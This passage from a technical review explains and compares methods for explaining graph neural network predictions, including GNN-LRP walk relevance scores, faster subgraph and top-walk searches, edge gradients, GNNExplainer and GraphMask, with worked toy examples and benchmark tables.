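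The parameter γ limits the size of scores that cancel each other. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 received contributions of 3 and −2. With γ = 0, their shares are 3 and −2. With γ = 1, the positive contribution doubles to 6, the total becomes 4, and the shares are 1.5 and −0.5. With γ = 3, they are 1.2 and −0.2. The difference grows with depth. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes the positive share to its counterpart in the layer below and the negative share to the other neuron. After four layers, a relevance of 1 becomes 313 and −312 with γ = 0, but only about 2.4 and −1.4 with γ = 3. Both pairs add up to 1, so conservation can't be used to decide which explanation is better.

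The derivation does not fix the value of γ. Schnake and colleagues use 3 to explain the sentiment model's prediction for their example sentence, and 2 and 1 in the two layers of a small network for synthetic graphs. For an image classifier, they use 0.5 in the earliest block they explain, half as much in each later block, and 0 in the final classifier.

With γ above zero, the scores are no longer the terms of a single Taylor expansion of the whole network. Schnake and colleagues justify them with deep Taylor decomposition, which makes a simple expansion at every neuron. They assume that a neuron's relevance equals its value multiplied by a factor that stays approximately constant when the layer below changes. They show that applying the rule once gives relevance of the same form in the layer below, so the argument can be repeated down to the input. This requires sharing relevance neuron by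 neuron, because under a similar rule that shares it between whole nodes, relevance no longer has this form after one layer. The argument makes the rule reasonable, but the rule is still an approximation.

Other architectures need variants of this rule. A graph isomorphism network applies a small multilayer network after summing over the neighbours, so the relevance first passes back through that small network by standard LRP and then divides among the neighbours. Schnake and colleagues also give a rule for spectral networks, which use several graph matrices.

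### The seven walks

In the three-word network, every vector has one number and every trained weight is 1, so the rule reduces to simple fractions. The output is 7, of which "very" contributed 4, "good" 2 and "not" 1 in the second layer. The rule then divides each of these amounts among the words that sent messages in the first layer.

| Walk (input, layer 1, layer 2) | Share in layer 2 | Share in layer 1 | Relevance |
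| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good, good, good | 2/7 | 3/2 | 3 |
| very, good, good | 2/7 | 1/2 | 1 |
| not, good, good | 2/7 | −2/2 | −2 |
| good, very, good | 4/7 | 3/4 | 3 |
| very, very, good | 4/7 | 1/4 | 1 |
| good, not, good | 1/7 | 3/1 | 3 |
| not, not, good | 1/7 | −2/1 | −2 |

Each relevance is 7 multiplied by the two shares, and the seven relevances add up to 7. They equal the starting values of the words, as they should in a network that only adds. The table assumes γ = 0, but any other value would give the same scores because the factor 1 + γ cancels out when all weights equal 1.

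In a real network the shares at each step form a matrix, with one entry for every pair of neurons. Xiong and colleagues write the relevance of a walk as the product of these matrices, applied to the relevance at the last layer. They compare this product to the probability of a path in a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the one before. Unlike probabilities, the shares can be negative or larger than 1, like the 3/1 in the table.

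Adding up the walk scores by starting word gives 9 for "good", 2 for "very" and −4 for "not". These node scores also add up to 7, but they poorly predict the output when a word is removed. Without "very", they predict 9 − 4 = 5, but the actual output is 2, because the score for "good" includes 3 from the walk "good, very, good", which is removed along with "very". The four walks that avoid "very" score 3, −2, 3 and −2, which add up to the correct 2. Without "not", the node scores predict 11, while the remaining walks give the correct 8.

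### One score from one backward pass

Programming the rule by hand for every architecture would be tedious. Schnake and colleagues instead rewrite the forward pass so that the automatic differentiation in standard software computes the walk's relevance. The rewritten network gives the same output but has different gradients. For a GCN, the procedure is:

1. At each layer, compute p(k) with the modified weights ŵ.
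2. Multiply p(k) by the ratio of the neuron's normal value to p(k). This restores the normal value, but the software treats the ratio as a constant, so the gradient passes only through p(k).
3. Apply a mask that leaves the walk's node at that layer unchanged and freezes all the others. Frozen nodes keep their values but pass no gradient back.
4. Differentiate the output with respect to the starting vector of the walk's first node, multiply the result by that vector entry by entry, and add up the products.

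For the walk "good, very, good", the mask freezes "good" and "not" after the first layer. The output is still 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. If the starting value of "good" rises by 1, the change passes only through "very" and raises the output by 1, so the gradient is 1 and the relevance is 1 × 3 = 3. Without the mask, the change passes through all three words, so the gradient is 3 and the result is 9, the node score of "good". Removing the mask from a layer therefore adds up the relevance of the walks through every node in that layer, which is useful when the reader does not need to know which node the information passed through.

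Schnake and colleagues count one forward and one backward pass for each walk. This takes little computation for one walk but a lot for all of them. Xiong and colleagues later developed faster ways to find the highest-scoring walks.

### The node-flipping comparison

Schnake and colleagues compared GNN-LRP with other methods by using node-flipping on seven prediction tasks. In three of the tasks, different GNNs classified synthetic graphs of 20 nodes. New nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many neighbours in one class of graph, and to nodes with few in the other. The fourth task used a sentiment classifier that takes syntax trees as input. Two more used SchNet, a network for molecules, to predict energy and dipole moment. The last used VGG-16, an image classifier that they treated as a GNN on a grid of image positions.

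The order of the flips depends on an estimate of how much each subgraph contributes. For methods that score nodes or edges, the estimate is the sum of the scores inside the subgraph. For GNN-LRP and GNN-GI, it is the sum over all bags whose edges lie inside the subgraph, as in the predictions of 2 and 8 above. In the activation task, the experimenter adds the node that raises the estimate most at each step, and a higher average output is better. In the pruning task, the experimenter removes the node that should change the prediction least, so a smaller average change in the output is better.

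Adding one node at a time can disadvantage the walk methods, since two nodes may matter only together. To reduce this problem, the experimenters sometimes chose a node by its individual score instead.

The competing methods include GNNExplainer, which optimises a separate edge mask for each graph, and node scores computed with either gradient × input or LRP, as Pope and colleagues proposed. Each cell below gives the activation score, then the pruning score.

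| Task | GNN-LRP | GNN-GI | GNNExplainer | Node scores (LRP) | Random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic, GCN | 2.72 / 1.93 | 1.86 / 2.20 | 2.65 / 2.10 | 2.29 / 2.55 | 0.75 / 3.39 |
| Synthetic, isomorphism network | 3.92 / 2.85 | 3.23 / 3.22 | 3.81 / 3.05 | 3.60 / 3.20 | 1.39 / 4.89 |
| Synthetic, spectral network | 2.29 / 2.22 | 0.87 / 2.58 | 1.30 / 2.61 | 1.39 / 2.78 | 0.04 / 3.77 |
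| Sentiment, GCN | 20.05 / 20.12 | 19.95 / 20.72 | 20.23 / 20.37 | 19.58 / 21.16 | 15.27 / 22.89 |
| Molecule energy, SchNet | 10.47 / 5.39 | 10.47 / 5.39 | 10.41 / 5.43 | 10.39 / 5.44 | 8.00 / 7.97 |
| Molecule dipole, SchNet | 1.09 / 0.26 | 1.09 / 0.26 | 1.01 / 0.28 | 0.87 / 0.40 | 0.38 / 0.61 |
| Images, VGG-16 | 14.04 / 6.05 | 12.03 / 7.78 | not tested | 13.18 / 6.67 | 7.90 / 11.47 |

GNN-LRP has the best score, or shares it with GNN-GI, in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception is activation on the sentiment model, where GNNExplainer scored 20.23 against 20.05. On pruning the same model, where lower is better, GNN-LRP was ahead with 20.12 against 20.37. Schnake and colleagues report averages without error bars, so it is hard to tell whether gaps this small are meaningful. The sentiment model was small, with ten numbers per word and about 77% accuracy. On the SchNet tasks, GNN-LRP and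 GNN-GI are the same method because the architecture required setting γ to zero.

Adding up GNN-LRP's walk scores by their first node gives exactly the scores in the node column, so comparing the two columns shows what is lost by summing. Walk scores did better on every task, though only slightly for molecular energy. The choice of rule also matters. On VGG-16, node scores from LRP beat walk scores from gradient × input on both measures, so on this deep network, scoring walks instead of nodes did not make up for a noisy rule.

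### Two networks that compute the same function

Like LRP, GNN-LRP can assign different relevances to inputs of two networks that compute the same function. Schlichtkrull and colleagues object to this lack of implementation invariance. For example, suppose a decoder receives two positive numbers, a and b, and outputs a − b, or zero if the result is negative. One version does this in a single neuron. The other first computes 2a − b in a hidden neuron with a ReLU, and then subtracts a. Both output 1 when a is 3 and b is 2. With γ = 1, the single neuron gives a relevance of 1.5 to a and −0.5 to b, while the two-step version gives them about 1.32 and −0.32. This difference carries over to the relevance of any walk that delivered a to the decoder.

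With γ = 0, both versions give 3 and −2, because without biases the rule then equals gradient × input, and a gradient depends only on the function. The objection therefore applies to the robust form of GNN-LRP but not to the GNN-GI baseline. However, GNN-GI gives noisier scores and, wherever the two differ in the table above, worse results. A user who insists on implementation invariance has to accept the noisier scores and worse results or choose another kind of method.

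### Do the backward rules reflect the model?

Schlichtkrull and colleagues also question the faithfulness of backward rules. They cite, among other papers, *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019), which found that many such rules largely ignore the later layers of a network. Since those layers determine the final prediction, an explanation that ignores them cannot be faithful.

Some LRP rules count only positive contributions, so the shares of relevance they assign are never negative. Passing relevance through many layers of such shares is like averaging repeatedly. For example, in a network with two neurons per layer, each neuron might pass 60% of its relevance to its counterpart below and 40% to the other neuron. If one top neuron starts with all the relevance, the split after four layers is 50.08% to 49.92%. Starting with the other neuron reverses these two numbers, so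 the layers below receive almost the same pattern in either case. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a product of non-negative matrices converges in this way.

They tested this on image classifiers by explaining both the correct class and a randomly chosen class for the same image. The rules that converge produced almost identical heat maps for the two classes, with a similarity close to 1, whereas the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Replacing the trained weights with random ones divided the methods in the same way. The rule that uses only positive contributions converged almost completely even in a six-layer network.

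GNN-LRP lies between two of the rules in that study. With γ = 0 and no biases, it corresponds to the LRP rule that equals gradient × input, which did not converge. As γ grows, negative contributions count for less and the rule approaches the positive-only rule, which converged fastest. At γ = 3, a negative weight counts a quarter as much as a positive weight of the same size. Sixt and colleagues did not test intermediate values or any GNN. They tested a mixed scheme, with the gradient × input rule in the final layers and a converging rule below, and found that it only partly solved the problem. Schnake and colleagues' settings for VGG-16 follow a similar pattern, with γ at zero in the classifier and larger in the earlier blocks.

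Gui and colleagues make a related criticism of the other end of the range. They write that GNN-LRP follows the gradient × input scheme and that this scheme fails the test with random weights. Sixt and colleagues' results suggest instead that gradient × input responds to the weights and that the risk grows with γ.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) gives a different explanation for why such heat maps barely change when the weights do. It argues that the maps represent the input information the network used, not a score for each input. If the same holds for walks, a walk's high relevance would be evidence that information passed along it, but weaker evidence of how much the walk mattered to the prediction.

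The node-flipping results support GNN-LRP here. An explanation unrelated to the model's behaviour should do no better than a random order, and GNN-LRP did much better on all seven tasks. But node flipping cannot rule out that the explanations are partly insensitive to the later layers, because an explanation can pick out the important nodes of a graph without being specific to the class. The test with random weights would check this directly, and it takes little compute to run on a GNN at the value of γ the user intends to use.

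### Attention layers

Schlichtkrull and colleagues' remaining practical objection is that backward methods still need significant engineering for some GNNs, such as those that aggregate messages by attention. An attention layer computes λ(J,K) with an exponential function, which is neither piecewise linear nor positively homogeneous. The output is then no longer a polynomial in fixed edge weights, so the exactness proof does not apply.

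One can freeze the attention weights at their computed values and apply the GCN rule, but the walk scores then don't account for how those weights were computed. Schnake and colleagues give no rule for attention, though they expect GNN-LRP to extend to more advanced architectures, and LRP rules for transformers now exist. Schlichtkrull and colleagues' method avoids the problem by learning which messages are unnecessary to the model, so it doesn't require a separate rule for each layer type.

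## Can the important walks be found without scoring them all?

GNN-LRP needs one backward pass for every walk, and the number of walks grows exponentially with depth. In the three-word network, 7 walks end at "good" after two layers, 99 after five and 8,119 after ten. But a reader usually wants only the total for a group of walks, such as those inside one part of a molecule, or the few walks with the highest relevance. In 2022 Xiong and colleagues showed how to compute such totals layer by layer, and their 2023 paper adapts the method to search for the top walks.

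### Sums and maxima, one layer at a time

Both methods work because the relevance of a walk is a product. Pick one neuron in each layer, so that the walk runs between single neurons instead of whole nodes. Its relevance is

R = t₁ · t₂ · … · t_L · r

Here r is the relevance of the walk's neuron in the last layer, and each t is the share that one neuron passes to a neuron in the layer before it under the LRP rule. A share depends only on the two neurons it connects. Xiong and colleagues point out that the probability of a route through a Markov chain is a product of the same form. Standard algorithms for summing or maximising such products already existed, including one Viterbi published in 1967.

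These algorithms save work because walks have steps in common. Suppose one walk uses the shares a and then b, and another uses a and then c. Their scores add up to ab + ac = a(b + c), and the larger score is a · max(b, c) if a is not negative. So the algorithm can combine everything between a neuron and the output into one number, and reuse it for every walk that reaches the neuron. In the ten-layer word network, this takes 66 multiplications, one for each connection that can lead to the output, instead of 8,119 backward passes.

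### The total for a subgraph

To add up all the walks that stay inside a subgraph S, Xiong and colleagues use a rule they call sGNN-LRP, the "s" standing for subgraph:

r(J) = the sum of T(J,K) · r(K) over every node K in S

In this formula, r(K) is the vector of relevances that have reached node K's neurons, and T(J,K) is the matrix of shares that those neurons pass to node J in the layer before. GNN-LRP follows one node K per layer. sGNN-LRP sums the relevance over all the nodes of S in each layer and discards any that goes to nodes outside S.

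Suppose S consists of "good" and "very" in the three-word network, with all edge weights equal to 1. The output at "good" is 7, and the second layer divides it into 4 for "very", 2 for "good" and 1 for "not". The algorithm discards the 1. In the first layer, the 4 divides into 3 for "good" and 1 for "very". The 2 divides into 3 for "good", 1 for "very" and −2 for "not", and the algorithm discards the −2. The four values left in the first layer add up to 8, the sum of the four walks inside S. This exceeds the output of 7 because the three walks through "not" add up to −1.

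sGNN-LRP requires only a small change to the GNN-LRP code. To score a single walk, GNN-LRP uses a mask that freezes all nodes but one in each layer. sGNN-LRP changes the mask to freeze only the nodes outside S in every layer, so that one backward pass gives the total for all walks within S. This takes time proportional to L|S|², where |S| is the number of nodes in S, whereas adding up the walks one by one takes time that grows like |S|^L.

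Xiong and colleagues timed both approaches on an ordinary processor, using five-node subgraphs throughout. BA-2motif contains synthetic 25-node graphs with a planted motif. Graph-SST2 contains sentences turned into parse trees and labelled by sentiment. REDDIT-BINARY contains online discussions with about 430 users each.

| Dataset | Layers | Walk by walk | sGNN-LRP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BA-2motif | 3 | 0.22 s | 4.2 ms |
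| BA-2motif | 5 | 6.1 s | 6.4 ms |
| BA-2motif | 7 | 142 s | 9.8 ms |
| MUTAG | 3 | 4.2 s | 28.9 ms |
| Graph-SST2 | 3 | 316 s | 29.9 ms |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 5 | failed | 195 ms |

"Failed" means the computation ran out of memory or took longer than six minutes. On BA-2motif, each addition of two layers multiplied the walk-by-walk time by about 25, as expected with five choices of node per layer, but increased sGNN-LRP's time by only about 50%. On Graph-SST2, where the network has only three layers, sGNN-LRP was still about 10,000 times faster.

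Fast totals also make it practical to measure what several nodes contribute jointly. For "good" and "very", subtract the walks that stay on one word from the total of 8. One such walk stays on "good", with a relevance of 3, and none stays on "very", because every walk ends at "good". The joint contribution is therefore 5. For three groups, such as the carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms of a molecule, the calculation is

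R(CNO) − R(CN) − R(CO) − R(NO) + R(C) + R(N) + R(O)

The single-group terms are added back because each has been subtracted twice. Seven backward passes are enough to compute the whole expression.

Such a total ignores every walk that leaves S even once, so it measures how far S suffices for the prediction, but not what would happen if S were missing. Xiong and colleagues also define a generalised score that includes every walk that visits S, with each walk's contribution multiplied by α for each of its nodes outside S. With α = 0 this is the original total, and with α = 1 all walks that visit S count in full. For the single word "very", the score is 0 when α = 0, 1.5 when α = 0.5, and 5 when α = 1. The last value equals the fall in the output, from 7 to 2, when you remove "very".

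On BA-2motif the best α was close to 0, probably because the nodes outside the motif are random and carry no information about the label. On MUTAG and Graph-SST2 a larger α often gave better node-flipping results. With α tuned separately for each method, sGNN-LRP beat GNNExplainer and two simpler baselines in six of eight comparisons. That result is somewhat optimistic, because a user would have to choose α in advance. The paper leaves a procedure for choosing it to future work.

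### The top walks between neurons

Replacing the sum at each neuron with a maximum would find the walk with the highest relevance if no shares were negative. But if a share of −2 can continue with 1 or −3, the products are −2 and 6, so keeping the larger continuation would discard the better walk. Xiong and colleagues therefore ignore the signs and first search for the walks with the largest absolute relevance. They call the algorithm EMP-neu, for exact max-product search for neuron-level walks.

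In the word network so far, three walks tie for the highest relevance, 3. Reducing the edge weight between "very" and "good" to 0.8 and between "not" and "good" to 0.9 separates them and lowers the output to 5.35. The walks then score as follows.

| Walk (input, layer 1, layer 2) | Relevance |
| --- | --- |
| good, good, good | 3 |
| good, not, good | 2.43 |
| good, very, good | 1.92 |
| not, good, good | −1.8 |
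| not, not, good | −1.8 |
| very, good, good | 0.8 |
| very, very, good | 0.8 |

The second layer passes 2.72 to "very", 2 to "good" and 0.63 to "not". If you followed the largest amount, you would go to "very" and get the third-best walk. EMP-neu instead goes through all layers before choosing a route. For each word in the input layer, it compares the ways forward and stores the best one. From "good", the route through "good" gives 3, compared with 2.43 through "not" and 1.92 through "very". No other starting word gives more than 3, so "good, good, good" ranks first.

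To find the next walk, the algorithm splits all the remaining walks into groups by the first position where they differ from the winner:

1. Walks that start at another word. The largest absolute relevance here is 1.8.
2. Walks that start at "good" but move to another word in layer 1. The best here is "good, not, good", with 2.43.
3. Walks that match in the first two positions and end at another word. There are none, because the prediction is read at "good".

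The second-best walk is therefore "good, not, good". The algorithm then splits the group that this walk came from in the same way, which leaves only "good, very, good" with 1.92. This is still larger than the 1.8 in the first group, so it comes third. The two walks of −1.8 come next. Someone who wants only positive walks can skip them, but to find the four best positive walks, the search has to go down to sixth place in the ranking by absolute value.

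Additional walks take little extra time, because the algorithm has already stored the best continuation from every neuron and only has to make a new choice in one layer of each group. With M nodes and at most N neurons per node, finding the first walk takes time proportional to LM²N². Continuing to K̃ walks in the absolute ranking adds time proportional to K̃L²MN. The user can stop at any point without choosing the number of walks beforehand.

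The more of the top walks are negative, the further K̃ must exceed the number of positive walks the user wants. In ten MUTAG molecules, more than half of the top walks were positive when γ was at least 0.2, so K̃ would usually be less than double the number wanted. It can be much larger. Xiong and colleagues list the top 100 walks for two BA-2motif graphs, and in one of them the first 64 are all negative.

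On these two graphs, EMP-neu produced the same rankings as an exhaustive search, taking 3.4 seconds where the exhaustive search took over three hours. The lists would not help a reader much, though. In the other graph, the first 54 walks have practically the same relevance, and all 100 run through the same sequence of neuron positions, differing only in the nodes.

### Why summing over neurons blocks an exact search

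Readers want walks between nodes. The relevance of such a walk is the sum of the relevances of all the neuron-level walks inside it. Many weak neuron-level walks can add up to a large total, so the most relevant neuron-level walk may run through different nodes from the most relevant node-level walk.

Searching for the node-level walk directly is difficult because each node holds several numbers. Suppose node X has two neurons and receives messages from ten nodes. Each of the ten supplies a tenth of the first neuron's input, and one of them, A, supplies all of the second neuron's input. After X, a walk can continue to the output through node P or node Q.

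| Route after X | Relevance at X's two neurons | Total at X | Best complete walk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through P | 5 and 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Through Q | 2 and 2 | 4 | 2.2 |

The route through P has the higher total at X, but that total divides equally among ten walks. On the route through Q, A receives 0.2 from the first neuron and all 2 from the second. The best route is therefore through Q for walks from A, but through P for walks from any of the other nine nodes, where P gives 0.5 and Q gives 0.2. The algorithm can't choose the best route from X until it knows which node comes earlier in the walk.

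This problem would not arise if each node had a single non-negative number, because an earlier share would scale both routes equally and preserve their order. An exact search over nodes with several numbers may have to keep many partial walks for each node, and would then lose the computational savings of the layer-by-layer method.

### AMP-ave

Xiong and colleagues use an approximation called AMP-ave. At each node, it keeps only the continuation whose relevance, summed over the neurons, is largest. In the example, it would keep P and miss the walk worth 2.2. But it tracks each neuron's relevance separately along the route it keeps, so it correctly scores every walk it finds and errs only when it chooses the wrong route.

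The "ave" refers to the averaging that justifies the choice. If a node supplies about the same share of the input to every neuron of the next node, the columns of the matrix T are alike, so you can replace each with their average. If A supplied a tenth of each neuron's input in the example, the walk from A would score 0.5 through P and 0.4 through Q, and AMP-ave would choose correctly.

AMP-ave's running time grows at the same rate as EMP-neu's, but it needs much less memory because it can work from the network's weights and node vectors without storing every matrix of shares. For one layer of a network with 1,000 nodes and 32 neurons per node, it stores about a million numbers instead of about a billion.

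Xiong and colleagues tested AMP-ave on ten correctly classified graphs from each of four datasets. The graphs were small enough to find the true top walks by exhaustive search, so they could check how many AMP-ave recovered. AMP-ave was generally accurate when γ was 0.2 or more, and inaccurate at γ = 0. They also measured how similar the columns were, with γ falling from 3 in the first layer to 0 in the last. The average cosine similarity between a column and the mean column was above 0.8 on all four datasets (1 means they point in the same direction).

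Xiong and colleagues regard the failure at γ = 0 as minor because people rarely use that setting for GNNs. But γ = 0 is the setting that gives the same explanation for two networks computing the same function, and the molecular network SchNet required it. Also, when columns are similar, the relevance passed down hardly depends on which neuron held it above. Sixt and colleagues criticise this in backward rules that largely ignore the later layers. So the setting that makes the search reliable may make the scores less specific to the prediction.

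The paper gives no guarantee of accuracy. It suggests grouping neurons with similar columns and searching over the groups. This should reduce the error, but the time would again grow exponentially with depth, with the number of groups as the base.

### The infection graph

In the main test, Xiong and colleagues simulated an epidemic in 100 populations of 1,000 people, each with random contacts and 2% of its people infected at the start. In each of four time steps, carriers infected each of their contacts with a probability of 0.6. The four-layer network trained on 80 of these populations reached 82.5% accuracy on the other 20. A predictor that knew the infection probability and simulated every case 1,000 times reached 83.1%, so the network had little room to improve.

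The true chain of infection was among AMP-ave's top five walks in 94.22% of cases, close to the rate for the predictor that knew the simulation. For comparison, Xiong and colleagues built walks from the edges that integrated gradients scored highest, ranking each walk by the sum or the product of its edge scores, and both versions did clearly worse. The 94% recall also suggests that the network used the chains, because an accurate search would not otherwise have found them so often.

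The timings below are in seconds. Integrated gradients and GNNExplainer score edges, so they do less than a search for walks.

| Method | BA-2motif | Infection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMP-ave, top walk | 0.003 | 0.137 |
| AMP-ave, top 25 walks | 0.123 | 1.217 |
| AMP-ave, top 1,000 walks | 2.574 | 86.0 |
| Integrated gradients, edges | 0.124 | 0.514 |
| GNNExplainer, edges | 0.371 | 60.6 |
| GNN-LRP, all walks | 15.9 | over 10¹¹ (estimate) |

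The last figure, more than 3,000 years, overstates what AMP-ave saves on this graph. It appears to include all 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ sequences of five people, including sequences that link people who never met. The graphs average about four edges per person, so with a self-loop there are about five choices at each step and roughly 5⁴ = 625 walks that end at a given person. Scoring only these would take about a minute, even at a tenth of a second each. The number of walks still grows exponentially with depth, and ten layers on the same graph would give nearly ten million per person. In denser graphs it grows faster.

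A short list of top walks also omits the evidence against a prediction. For one molecule that causes mutations, the top ten walks identified the group of atoms responsible, a nitrogen group attached to a carbon ring. The full GNN-LRP explanation also marked carbon atoms that counted against the prediction.

### A claim of exact search

He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* that AMP-ave is a version of a textbook algorithm for finding the longest path in a graph without cycles. The unrolled network has no cycles because every connection leads to the next layer. The search only has to visit nodes and edges that exist, so a tighter estimate of the running time replaces M² with the number of nodes plus the number of edges. For the infection graphs, that is about 5,000 instead of a million.

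They also present an algorithm that they say finds the most relevant node-level walk exactly in any GNN without skip connections (links that carry a node's vector past a layer). It ranks walks by gradient × input, as GNN-GI does, though a user can substitute the LRP matrices. In a test, they trained a four-layer network to predict how many steps separate a person from the nearest infected person. For people with only one shortest chain of infection, the algorithm recovered the chain in 99.07% of cases, compared with 91.12% for AMP-ave, and both took about eight seconds.

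The claim of exactness is doubtful. The textbook algorithm is exact when each edge has a single score, but a GNN has a matrix for each edge. He and colleagues' algorithm keeps only one partial walk at each node, chosen by the total over the node's neurons. In the example with ten senders, it would keep the route through P and return a walk worth 0.5, although one worth 2.2 exists. Delaying the final sum over neurons ensures that the kept walk is scored correctly, but doesn't recover the discarded ones.

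With γ = 0 and no biases, this choice appears to be the same as AMP-ave's, so the eight-point gap is hard to explain. He and colleagues describe AMP-ave as averaging the columns of the LRP matrices, but the procedure in the 2023 paper uses the average only to justify its choice of route. If their comparison ran the averaged version, the gap would show how much averaging worsens the results. Their result is still good evidence that keeping the full vectors works well in practice, at least on this task.

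### Gradients for each edge in each layer

A simpler alternative is to score every edge separately in every layer, which takes one backward pass. He and colleagues show that in a linear GNN without biases, the gradient for an edge in one layer equals the change in the output when you delete the edge from that layer. It also equals the summed relevance of all walks that use the edge in that layer. In the word network with all weights at 1, the second-layer edge from "very" to "good" has a score of 4, the sum of two walks whose relevances are 3 and 1, and deleting the edge lowers the output from 7 to 3.

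The equality holds only if the edge has a separate weight in each layer. If the edge between "very" and "good" has the same weight in both layers, the gradient for that weight is 8, which counts the round trip from "good" twice. Deleting the edge lowers the output by only 5.

ReLUs break the equality because deleting a message can switch a neuron on or off. He et al. argue that the equality should still hold on average if every ReLU is active independently and with the same probability. That is a strong assumption for a trained network, whose neurons respond to particular inputs. Still, on their infection task, the gradients for each layer closely matched the effects of deleting messages.

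In experiments with masks that cover the whole input graph, GNNExplainer mostly followed the sign of the gradient. It kept edges with positive gradients and removed the rest, so edges that were evidence against the prediction got the same score as irrelevant ones. The cosine similarity between its mask and the set of edges with positive gradients was 0.998 in a one-layer network that compares the numbers of red and blue neighbours, and 0.85 in the four-layer infection network.

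The argument for this requires the gradient to keep its sign as the edge's weight falls from 1 to 0. He et al. tested this on eight real datasets with three types of GNN. The gradient changed sign for only a small percentage of edges in predictions about single nodes, but for nearly all edges in predictions about whole graphs. For whole-graph predictions, a gradient measured on the intact graph can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of removing an edge.

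## Can relevant paths be found by deleting messages?

Relevance scores and gradients only estimate what a message contributes. An experimenter can also delete the message, run the model again and compare the outputs. This needs no sharing rule and works for any type of layer, but it is hard to decide which messages to delete together. Schlichtkrull and colleagues rule out erasure search because it has to try too many combinations. Even a search limited to keeping three messages would be infeasible. With 1,000 edges and three layers, there are 3,000 messages and about 4.5 billion ways to keep just three of them. At a thousand runs per second, trying them all would take 52 days for one prediction.

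Practical methods therefore learn which messages to delete by gradient descent, or estimate their importance from random deletions.

### Soft masks for one example

*GNNExplainer* (2019) avoids the search by letting edges be partly present. It gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1, multiplies the edge's weight by that value, and adjusts all the values together by gradient descent. The aim is to maximise mutual information, which measures how much knowing the masked graph reduces uncertainty about the prediction. As *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2021) explains, for a trained network this comes down to making the prediction on the masked graph as certain as possible. In the form that He and colleagues give, GNNExplainer minimises

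cross-entropy + α · (sum of the mask values) + β · (average entropy of the mask values)

The cross-entropy is small when the network still assigns a high probability to its original class. The second term penalises large explanations. The third pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1, since the entropy is 0.69 at a value of 0.5 but only 0.06 at 0.01. The user chooses α and β.

Learning a mask takes far less computation than erasure search, but it weakens the guarantee that a removed message can't affect the prediction. Each mask value comes from a sigmoid function, which never reaches zero, so a little of every message still gets through, and later layers may amplify it. Fractional edges can also create evidence that the original graph didn't contain. Xiong and colleagues call this the "introduced evidence" problem and note that nearly binary masks reduce it. In its usual form, GNNExplainer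 also learns one value per edge for the whole network, so it can't show in which layer the model used the edge.

### GraphMask

Schlichtkrull and colleagues' method, GraphMask, learns a separate gate for every edge in every layer. If m is the message from node u to node v in layer k, the model receives this instead:

m̃ = z · m + (1 − z) · b

A gate z of 1 leaves the message unchanged, and a gate of 0 replaces it with b, a learned baseline vector that all edges in the layer share. The baseline keeps the model's inputs close to the range they had in training. Suppose a node adds up ten messages with values near 5 and only one of them matters. Deleting the other nine lowers the total from about 50 to 5, which may be outside that range. Replacing each of the nine with 5 keeps the total near 50 but removes the information specific to those messages.

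A small neural network, the gate classifier, computes z from the vectors of the two nodes before the layer and the message between them. It does not receive the final prediction or anything from later layers. To explain a new example, the user follows these steps:

1. Run the original model and record its node vectors and messages.
2. Compute a gate for every edge in every layer.
3. Run the model again with the gated messages. From the second layer on, it computes messages from node vectors that the earlier gates have already changed.
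4. Compare the two predictions. If they agree, the messages with closed gates were superfluous.

Training leaves the original model's weights fixed and changes only the gate classifier and the baselines. Over a dataset, it minimises

(number of gates that are not zero) + λ · (D − β)

D measures how far the output with gates differs from the original output, and β is the tolerance, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues set to 0.03 for all tasks. (This β is unrelated to GNNExplainer's.) λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts to keep D within β. While D exceeds β, λ rises and training gives more weight to preserving the output. When D falls below β, λ shrinks and more gates close. The user therefore chooses an acceptable error instead of a penalty for explanation size.

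The L0 norm is the number of non-zero gates, so a penalty on it falls only when a gate reaches exactly zero. A penalty on the sum of the gates would be easier to optimise, but reducing a gate from 1 to 0.1 would remove 90% of its penalty, even though later layers might still recover all the information from the scaled-down message.

Gradient descent can't minimise this count directly, because moving a gate from 0.4 to 0.3 leaves it unchanged. GraphMask therefore draws each gate at random from the Hard Concrete distribution, which can produce exact zeros but still gives useful gradients:

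s = sigmoid[(log u − log(1 − u) + a) / τ]

z = l + s · (r − l), with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, a is the gate classifier's output, and τ is a constant that Schlichtkrull and colleagues set to 1/3. The limits l and r lie slightly outside the range from 0 to 1. If they are −0.1 and 1.1, a = 2 gives a gate of exactly 1 in 77% of draws and exactly 0 in 6%, while a = −4 gives exactly 0 in 96% of draws. The probability of a non-zero gate changes smoothly with a, so training can minimise the expected number of non-zero gates. This probability is also the edge's score in the explanation, and in Schlichtkrull and colleagues' experiments it ended up close to 0 or 1.

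Schlichtkrull and colleagues add 2 to a so that all gates are open when training starts, which they describe as essential for learning. They also add gates one layer at a time, from the top layer down.

### Counting coloured edges

Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested GraphMask on a task where they knew which edges the model needed. Each graph is a star with 6 to 12 outer nodes, each joined to the centre by a coloured edge. Each query is a pair of colours, and the model predicts whether the first is more common than the second. A one-layer GNN with separate weights for each colour answered every example correctly. It had to count both colours to do this, so a faithful explanation should keep every edge of those two colours and no others.

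They compared GraphMask with four other methods and with a non-amortised version of itself, which has no gate classifier and optimises the gates separately for each test example. One of the four, the information bottleneck, mixes each message with random noise instead of a learned baseline. For methods with graded scores, they chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on separate validation data.

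| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, non-amortised | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, amortised | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

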